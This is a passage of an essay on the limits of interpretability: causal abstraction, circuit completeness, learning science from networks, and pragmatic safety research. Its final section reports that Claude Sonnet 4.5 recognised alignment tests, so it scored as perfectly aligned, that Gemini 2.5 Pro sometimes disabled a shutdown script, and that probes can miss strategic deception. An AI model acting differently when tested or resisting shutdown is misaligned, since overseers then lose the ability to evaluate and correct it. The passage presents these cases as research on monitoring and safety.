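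An extra intervention rules out the small circuits, leaving only the account with both units. Setting either unit to 1 for a patient with normal blood sugar raises the score, but each small circuit predicts no change when the unit it leaves out is set to 1. In general, testing explanations on more questions can rule some out but cannot add new ones.

Further tests can also rule out every candidate explanation. In the gene example, suppose a researcher copies unit 1's activation from a patient with only gene b to a patient with neither gene. The activations are now 1 and 1. The "at least one, but not both" account predicts a high risk, and the rival account predicts a low one. If she instead copies unit 1's activation from a patient with only gene a to a patient with both genes, the activations are 2 and 0, and the two predictions are reversed. But the activations sum to 2 in both cases, so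 the network gives the same answer both times, and each account gets one case wrong. An explanation in terms of on-off signals can't fully describe this network, because the network adds numbers.

These interventions were easy to choose because the examples have only two units. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts or after researchers disable the main one, so they don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

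### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A network can spread one variable of an algorithm over many units, so researchers often use an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the variable, replace their values on a base input with their values on a source input, and convert the result back into activations. They train φ to make the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

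In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some pattern of activations for each possible output.

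The proof relies on the fact that a swap can produce a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. An unrestricted φ may convert that combination back into any unused pattern of activations, including one that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the answers.

The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that the algorithm could fit even networks that could not do the task. Language models read that one of two people gave something to the other, and had to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm had a single internal variable, recording whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible map, models with random weights matched the algorithm on practically all swaps. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task after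 about 3,000 training steps, but with a flexible map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, from random weights onwards. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

There is some evidence that this is overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that did not occur in its training examples, it failed, although maps had passed the usual test on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers therefore have to test an alignment on inputs that differ substantially from those used to find it.

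### Whether linear maps are safe

Researchers can also avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, as most studies already did. This assumes that networks store variables along directions in activation space. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences does so. The lack of known cases in large language models gives the restriction some support, but researchers who search only with linear methods are unlikely to find exceptions.

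Linear maps can also produce false explanations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a map can connect two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network. Suppose a language model stores the gender of a sentence's subject in a number g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but never uses g to choose the verb. The verb depends on another number n, which is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". All test sentences are singular. Now someone chooses the coordinates

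z = g + n and w = g

This map is linear and reversible, since n = z − w. A sentence about a man has z = −2 and w = −1, and one about a woman has z = 0 and w = 1. Copying only z from the woman's sentence to the man's gives n = 0 − (−1) = 1, so the model now writes "are". Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

The researchers found such a map for gender and verbs in the language model Pythia 1B. That explanation is not believable, but they also found a more believable one. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one to the tens, and according to a published benchmark, a language model might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, which almost always adds two-digit numbers correctly, the researchers seemed to find this carry using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. Changing the carry raised or lowered the answer by ten, as predicted.

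Further checks suggested that the carry was spurious. Removing the two directions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. Other components may have compensated, so this result is not conclusive. But the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the real dependence of verbs on whether their subjects are singular or plural, sentences already lay in the region that produced their own verb.

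Some differences between alignments are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. They prove which changes of coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on a given set of blocks. These are reversible changes within each block and rearrangements of the coordinates, provided researchers keep track of which block each coordinate belongs to.

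Mixing the blocks breaks at least one abstraction. Suppose two genes, a and b, each have their own block, and someone replaces a with r, which is 1 if exactly one gene is active. Setting a to 0 now means setting r to the value of b instead of to a constant. The theorem lets researchers ignore differences within blocks when they compare explanations, but it takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, so it can't show that they chose the right blocks.

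### Preferring better explanations

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and choose between them by their *explanatory virtues*, the features that make a theory more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to neural networks. Their list includes simplicity, the ability to connect different observations, and success on data that played no part in developing the explanation. An explanation should also be *hard to vary*, which they define as being at a local maximum of

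log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the complexity of the explanation E. No small change to such an explanation would improve its fit enough to justify the added complexity, or simplify it enough to justify the worse fit.

Success on new data is the strongest criterion here, because the alignment maps for random language models failed when the names changed. Simplicity is less decisive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these measures can rank two explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

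Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a real dispute of this kind. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024, explained how networks learn the same algebraic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent. They may have conflicted partly because neither explanation was complete.

### How much a circuit leaves out

The usual way to measure completeness is to keep only the circuit, replace the activations outside it with their averages, and see how much of the network's performance remains. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this in 2022 for the task of predicting the recipient's name. They found a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, and it retained 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one.

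A high percentage can still hide missing parts. In the hospital network with two redundant entries, the laboratory unit alone achieves 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same components K from the circuit C and from the full model M. If F measures performance, then

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small for every choice of K. The laboratory circuit fails, because without its one unit it can't recognise high blood sugar at all, whereas the full network still can. The name-predicting circuit also failed for some choices of K, so it was incomplete in ways that the 87% did not reveal.

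The percentage also depends on how researchers remove the other components. Joseph Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score can change greatly with apparently minor choices, such as whether to replace activations with an average or with those from another input. A circuit's percentage is therefore meaningful only alongside the procedure that produced it.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

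In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure of an explanation, which is whether it helps someone prove how accurate a network is with less work than testing it on every input. They studied small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or almost 17 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

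Someone who knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output can check how strongly attention favours larger numbers over smaller ones, and how reliably the network copies each number. They can then calculate the worst case these measurements allow. This takes far fewer calculations, but proves only a minimum accuracy. If the explanation misses something important, that minimum will be low or even useless.

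Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more closely allowed better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise, the small differences between each weight matrix and the tidy pattern in the explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which these differences all add up. In a real network they mostly cancel out, so an explanation can be nearly right and still give a poor guarantee. This problem is likely to get worse with more layers.

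The method helped with the dispute over the algebraic task. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi and Gross, developed a fuller explanation that combined parts of both earlier ones. For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, they turned it into proofs that ran about three times as fast as testing every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. Trying to turn an explanation into a proof can therefore show that the explanation omits something important, even when it predicts the network's behaviour well in ordinary tests.

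However, a proof of accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is unique. For the hospital's overdetermined network, someone could study either unit and prove that the score is right for every record in which the entries agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward several virtues at once, including accuracy and brevity. Nobody has come close to such a proof for a large language model, and it isn't obvious what the theorem should state, since there is no complete definition of a correct answer to an arbitrary prompt.

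### Coverage of language models

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a *replacement model*, which replaces the units in Haiku's non-attention layers with about 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For each prompt they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how active features influence each other and the next word.

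For example, when the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas that contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

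The replacement model alone predicted the same next word as the original for only about half the prompts in a varied set. To reproduce the original exactly on a given prompt, the researchers added *error nodes*, which contain whatever the features miss. An error node can influence the answer like any other node, but nobody can say what it represents. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain them.

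Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and even a successful graph covered only part of what the model did with that one prompt, so the result doesn't mean they understood a quarter of the model.

Later that year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. They then removed as many units as possible while keeping performance on a simple task at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models of similar overall ability.

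Some circuits were small enough to describe fully. In Python, a piece of text that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has one unit that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The researchers could explain circuits for harder tasks only in part. The models containing these circuits also need much more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and understanding them does not directly explain the models that people already use. Still, the results suggest that some of the difficulty of understanding networks comes from how we train them and not from the tasks.

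### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

An error node or a missing 13% of performance seems like a defect, but a description can also include too much detail. Critics of mechanistic explanation in the philosophy of science have accused its supporters of believing that more detail is always better. If more detail were always better, a list of all the hospital network's weights would be the best explanation of its scores.

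Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that adding details improves an explanation only if they are relevant, and that relevance depends on which outcomes are being contrasted. If a doctor asks why a patient's score was 0.8 instead of 0.4, the follow-up blood test may explain most of the difference. If she asks why it was 0.8 instead of 0.79, dozens of small weights may matter. A complete explanation contains everything that makes a difference to the chosen contrast and nothing else. Craver and Kaplan call this *Salmon-completeness*, after the philosopher whose partition also includes every relevant factor and excludes the rest. The mechanistic ideal is therefore closer to the minimal sufficient statistic than it first appears, although for them the relevant factors are parts of the mechanism, not differences between inputs.

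Their standard also changes how we should judge an attribution graph. If the question is why the model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento", even a large error node is irrelevant if it pushes equally towards both answers, but one that favours either answer leaves a gap in the explanation. A single percentage for the whole graph doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Explanations as fitted models

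*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that researchers fit to a network in order to answer a chosen set of causal questions about it. They have to specify three things: how often each question q comes up (a distribution μ), which explanations they will consider (a set 𝓔), and how to measure an error (a function D). The best explanation e has the lowest average error:

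L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

This covers many existing methods. For a probe, each question is which property an input has, and the permitted explanations are simple classifiers. For causal abstraction, each question is what happens after an interchange intervention, and the share of correct answers is 1 − L(e). If even the best permitted explanation has a high error, the researchers were considering the wrong kind of explanation, as with on-off signals in the gene example. If several explanations share the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

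The paper lets pragmatists choose the questions but requires them to state their choice, which addresses the worry that they could pick questions to favour the explanation they prefer. Once they have fixed all three ingredients, which explanations do best is a matter of fact. If an explanation answers every question correctly, they also can't make it the only one that does by dropping awkward questions, because that can only increase the number of rivals that answer all the remaining questions correctly.

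However, L(e) is an average, so it can hide errors on rare cases. If laboratory entries are missing for one patient in a thousand, a surrogate that ignores missing entries will have a very low error even if it is wrong about all those patients. The information bottleneck has the same weakness with small groups. A hospital that cares about rare cases has to give them enough weight in μ, so it must already suspect which ones matter.

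Sebastian Bordt and colleagues (2025) take a more modest view. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. One such statistic is how much the hospital network's score rises on average when the entry for the follow-up test changes from no to yes. Like the average income in a city, this number has one correct value and leaves out almost everything else. Unlike the statistics in Räz's account, which summarise a patient's record, it summarises the trained network.

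This view avoids much of the trouble with uniqueness, since two different statistics of the same function don't contradict each other. But researchers often want to claim that a particular component carries out a particular step, and a description of inputs and outputs can't support that claim. Even a causal statistic may not be enough. The average effect of removing a unit has one correct value, but it doesn't show that the computation takes place in that unit, because another unit may perform the same computation, as in the hospital network.

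Ayonrinde and Jaburi are realists about mechanisms. They hold that a network contains its own explanation, which they call the *ur-explanation*, consisting of the computations it performs on its learned representations. They argue that each model has only one ur-explanation, and that researchers' explanations are better the more closely they match it.

Realism isn't refuted just because many explanations fit the evidence. In the hospital network, both units affected the score even before anyone tried the intervention that showed it. But a realist needs evidence to tell the true explanation from its rivals, so identifiability matters at least as much to realists as to pragmatists. If two explanations predicted the same result for every possible intervention, pragmatists would have no reason to choose between them, and realists would have to say what makes one of them true. Méloux and colleagues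 compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions.

### Whether a full account is possible

A network's weights already determine the answer to every causal question about it, so people who want a full mechanistic account presumably want one short enough to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *principle of explanatory optimism* for the belief that such accounts exist for networks that generalize. They present it as a conjecture that must be true for mechanistic interpretability to succeed.

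The networks for modular addition support the conjecture, although researchers still disagree about how those networks combine the two numbers. The evidence from language models is much weaker. A graph that explains how a model handles one prompt doesn't show that a short account of the whole model exists, and Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go gives a reason to doubt that one does. Even if a short account exists, it may be impractical to find. Méloux and colleagues cite results on the computational difficulty of finding circuits, which suggest that no general method could find them quickly in every network.

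A complete account of a limited behaviour is a more realistic goal. The hospital could ask for an explanation that predicts the score to within 0.05 whenever up to three entries in a record are missing or wrong. Researchers could test such an explanation, show where it fails, and perhaps prove that it holds for every record. It might not cover most of the 32,141 weights, and two research groups might give different explanations that both pass. If those explanations predict different results for another intervention, the hospital can try that intervention on the network.

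## Whether we must understand a network to learn about the world from it

Even if an explanation of the hospital network's scores passes every test, it is about the network, and a medical researcher wants to know about diabetes. As Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *From Observation to Insight*, interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. If understanding the model and learning about the world are separate tasks, perhaps she can learn about diabetes from a network that nobody understands.

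### Sullivan on link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins on a checkerboard stand for people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although every coin would have stayed in place as a minority among its neighbours. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, whether it is run with coins or on a computer. It doesn't show whether real cities became segregated this way, which researchers only tested years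 later.

Sullivan's medical example is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of over 700,000 patients. They tested how well it could predict 78 medical problems from the earlier records of 76,214 patients who had new diagnoses in 2014. It raised predictive accuracy by 15% and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, how often patients were tested didn't help to identify those who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests, much as the invented hospital's network relies on the follow-up blood test.

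In her view, Deep Patient shows that researchers can predict many diseases from records, and it suggests correlations worth investigating. To explain why people fall ill, researchers would need clinical trials or long-term studies, and examining the weights more closely can't replace those.

Sullivan compares Deep Patient with two networks she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so they can learn from the patterns the network picks out. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its makers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming. Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity explains why we can learn more from some of these networks than from others.

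The comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Three cars with the same engine can differ in speed because of their tyres, but the engine still affects how fast each one goes. The third network is also a problem for her argument, because people could object that it relied on grooming only once they knew something about which features it used.

### Räz and Beisbart's reply

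Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. A network that predicts well or points to a promising correlation can give researchers some objectual understanding, a grasp of how things in a domain are connected. Explanatory understanding requires something close to the actual, or *how-actually*, explanation. Beisbart recalls in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that they objected that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations. Her examples are mostly *how-possibly* explanations, which describe only a possible cause. Even the question of how it is possible to predict so many diseases from records concerns prediction rather than disease.

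Sullivan compared the unknown details of a network to those of a subroutine that calculates factorials. Climate scientists can use the subroutine without knowing how it works, but they know what a factorial is and can check that the subroutine returns 120 for 5. Nobody has a comparable description of the function the hospital's network computes, or knows the correct function from records to diagnoses.

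If we don't know why a network succeeds, its success may have nothing to do with what explains the phenomenon. Sullivan could call this problem link uncertainty too. Räz and Beisbart answer that link uncertainty can't be separated from our lack of understanding of the network, since finding out which features the network uses reduces both.

This seems right, but the remedy they favour is less convincing. They hope for theorems that guarantee how well a network generalizes, because a network that provably does well even in the worst case probably doesn't rely on misleading correlations. Such a theorem would normally cover new patients from the same population. In that population, the doctor's decision to order a blood test does predict diabetes, so a network could satisfy the theorem while relying on that decision.

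### When a prediction contains an explanation

In 2025 Beisbart tried to reconcile the two sides. He considers a scientist who has trained a network to predict the weather and knows little else about it. The network predicts a thunderstorm. We can write the prediction as an argument: these are today's measurements, the weather develops as the network's function f describes, so there will be a thunderstorm. The only premise about how weather develops is f. A conventional weather simulation also amounts to an argument, but its premises include the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and explain many things besides weather.

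If f can be broken down into laws, causes or mechanisms, Beisbart says that the network *contains* an explanation. But the scientist doesn't know whether it does, so she has no explanation to accept or reason with. Beisbart thinks this problem isn't just link uncertainty, because it would remain even if she had strong evidence that the network tracks the correlations in the atmosphere correctly.

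He argues that the optimists have a different procedure in mind, in which researchers run a model many times with changed inputs. In one climate study, a simpler kind of machine-learning model reproduced the observed warming only when its input included human influence on the climate. This suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause, and researchers could learn this without looking inside the model. But the inference fails if the changed input is correlated with another cause that the model leaves out. To rule that out, scientists must already know a good deal about the climate.

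Beisbart's reconciliation leaves little room for Räz's statistical explanations. He requires an explanation to be an argument, and he calls Salmon's account implausible because its explanations aren't. This requirement excludes the statistical view by definition, without showing what someone with a sufficient statistic still lacks.

Suppose a hospital's network for predicting diabetes yields a sufficient statistic that separates patients on a certain drug from otherwise similar ones. The researcher has learned that taking the drug helps predict diabetes, but not why. Perhaps the drug causes diabetes, or perhaps doctors prescribe it for a complaint that is an early sign of diabetes. Either could produce the same records, and training on the same records from the same starting weights produces the same network. So the researcher couldn't tell which is true even by understanding every step of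 the network's computation, but could find out by running a trial that assigned the drug at random.

This is a strong argument for Sullivan's emphasis on outside evidence, and it applies to mechanistic explanations of a network as much as to statistical ones. But the researcher might never have thought of running a trial on this drug if no one had discovered that the network separates these patients.

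### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied planetary motion, where we know the right answer, as we often don't in medicine. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance.

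The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by treating them as ellipses, but he couldn't explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton explained it with a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They tested what it could learn from a few examples instead of searching its activations for the gravitational force. They reasoned that a network that already uses masses and distances should quickly learn to predict a quantity that depends only on them.

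For this transfer test, they trained the network further on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. For comparison, they gave the true masses, relative positions and velocities to a very simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar examples. This method did well with equally few examples.

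They then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including these two:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

In the first formula, the distance from the sun makes no difference. When the researchers applied the same search to a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. We probably shouldn't treat the strange formulas as laws the network follows, because the program returns its best formula even when the answers don't follow any. The disagreement between the samples is more informative than any one formula.

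Räz's account makes part of this failure less surprising. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun. Suppose two planets have orbits of the same size, but the first has a thousandth of the sun's mass and the second is 10,000 times lighter than the first. Their years differ in length by only about 0.05%, but the force on the first planet is 10,000 times as strong. A statistic that keeps only what helps predict positions will therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass, and nobody could calculate the force from it. To find the mass, astronomers need other evidence, such as the motion of the planet's moons.

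But missing masses can't be the whole explanation. In the transfer test, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal both masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

They found something similar in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they trained one of these networks further to output the board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of next moves. A minimal sufficient statistic for the legal next moves would also group together different boards that allow the same moves. Other researchers had read and edited the board position inside such a network, so a network may represent the board without using it to learn a new task.

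The orbit study counts against the idea that a good link to the world is enough. Newton's laws generated the data and the network's predictions were almost perfect, yet its answers about force did not lead to the law. Sullivan could reply that the relevant link, between the dependencies in the model and those among the planets, is missing. But the researchers had to experiment on the network to discover that, as Räz and Beisbart would expect. They also needed the correct forces for those experiments, which they knew only because Newton had already found the law.

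Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network in 2023, using observed orbits, but they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network and designed its connections to represent forces. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out". *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary transformer failed, a question Vafa and colleagues had left open.

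Results from biology are also mixed. Posner and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have found features for binding sites in protein models, but biologists already had that concept. In models trained on gene activity in single cells, researchers found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes regulate others. Those models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. Räz's account would lead us to expect this limit.

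### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Research on chess has produced a more encouraging result. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction v in a layer's activations. In any position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If an idea lies behind this preference, the activations z⁺ along the chosen line should point further in its direction than the activations z⁻ along a rejected line:

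v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

The inequality is reversed for ideas about what to avoid. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

They then tested whether another network could learn each idea. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions typical of the idea. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. In the examples they present, it improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate ideas.

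To check whether the remaining ideas were new, they recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Finally, four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and then tried further puzzles. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind these moves. In one example position, most players would continue an attack near the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to prepare to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

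Comparing four players with their own earlier results can't show how much of the gain came from the ideas and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style. The test for novelty compares AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games, so an idea that strong players already know could pass because they rarely get to use it.

The directions summarize representations, and Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept is close to that of a minimal sufficient statistic, since a concept should contain information that is useful for a task and nothing irrelevant. But the grandmasters would have learned nothing from the directions themselves, which are lists of numbers. The directions were enough for the researchers to select good teaching examples, and the players then worked out the ideas from the positions and moves, using what they already knew about chess.

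The study supports Sullivan in one respect, because the grandmasters learned from a network without knowing how it computes its moves. But link uncertainty is unusually low in chess. The rules are fixed, AlphaZero's strength is independent evidence that its plans work, and anyone who doubts a move can test it by playing on. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are much easier to check there than in science or medicine.

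Doctors could go through the same kind of training with Deep Patient and learn to agree with its predictions. They might then have learned something about disease, or only which patients their colleagues tend to test. To find out which, someone would have to test a group of patients regardless of whether any doctor was worried about them.

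## What the limits mean for interpretability research

Doctors can check what a network suggests about diabetes by testing patients. Developers of a language model have questions about the network itself, such as whether it is safer than their previous model or would deceive users in situations nobody has tested. A statistical summary can answer some of these questions, but others need a fuller explanation than anyone can yet give.

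### Five uses for an explanation

| Use | Is a statistical summary enough? | What makes it fail | What an intervention or a mechanism adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Usually, among similar models | A new model responds differently to the measurement | An intervention can remove the source of the distortion |
| Flagging a property at run time | Yes, for inputs like those in the tests | New kinds of input, or a very rare property | A mechanism can suggest when the signal will disappear |
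| Changing a behaviour | No, but it suggests where to intervene | The network doesn't use what the summary describes | An intervention shows the effect, and a mechanism helps predict side effects |
| Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Only if the same differences still matter | Old correlations break down | An intervention tests a suspected cause, and a mechanism shows when that cause operates |
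| Ruling out a hidden cause | No | The cause is rare, or in a format nobody checked | Interventions rule out particular suspects, and only a mechanism with full coverage could rule out the rest |

Developers can rank models using a number that rises and falls with the quality they care about, even if they don't know why it does. The ratio that Conklin and colleagues calculated for 47 language models is a modest example. Such a number misleads when a new model responds differently to the measurement. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, a score that alone would have ranked the model as perfectly aligned. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to the model becoming much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for test recognition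 from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, a method called *steering*, the rate rose to about 8%.

A monitor that runs while people use a model can rely on a probe whether or not the network uses the information the probe reads, as long as the probe finds what the developer is looking for. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said he had become a big convert to probes, which he called boring but effective. But a probe that does well in tests can still be of little use if what it looks for is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a million requests include 100 dangerous ones. The probe catches 95 of them and also flags 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

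Probes can also fail on new kinds of input. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had expected probes built on the latents of sparse autoencoders to work better on such inputs, because people could understand what the probes relied on. This turned out to be mostly false. They also warn that a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass its tests and miss strategic deception.

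To change a behaviour, developers have to find something that causes it, but they may not need to know much else. In a project that Nanda's team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked with training data in which every example contained the same misleading cue. They kept models from learning such cues by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. The hospital could try the same with the direction for a doctor's worry. But partial knowledge leaves it unclear what an intervention has changed. Several steering directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested, but they did not make it misbehave more often. The model may still have recognised the test, and someone who knew the mechanism could tell whether it had.

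A summary of past behaviour predicts new behaviour only if the same differences between inputs still matter. A causal explanation can do better, even if it doesn't describe the inside of the network. In one experiment at DeepMind, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. They predicted that the model would stop resisting if the prompt specified which instruction took priority. When the prompt gave priority to shutdown, the model always complied.

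Explanations in terms of internal parts don't automatically extend to new inputs either. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a 2023 study in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

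Ruling out a hidden cause is the hardest use, because it requires a claim about the entire network. Suppose the hospital has to guarantee that a patient's ethnicity never lowers her score. Probing for ethnicity or deleting it can't show this, because researchers can check only the formats they know and the records they try. To guarantee it, they would need an account of every route by which ethnicity could affect the score.

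### Practical tasks or full understanding

Nanda and his colleagues once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but at the end of 2025 they announced that they had turned to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. They changed direction partly because recent models do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests or cheating on tasks, and partly because full reverse-engineering had progressed less than they hoped. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with significant errors, networks compensate when researchers remove a part, and most techniques work poorly on models that use tools and write long chains of reasoning.

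Under their *pragmatic* programme, researchers pick a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and then a *proxy task*, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal in today's models. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail. A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

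The programme is partly a response to the team's experience in 2024, when they spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately a few latents could rebuild a layer's activations. The scores improved, but nobody could say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would make possible. They now want to judge ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks as well, though they think it should continue as one bet among several. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers take the pragmatic approach.

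Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse code models at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days later. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can immediately reveal several of the programmer's wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

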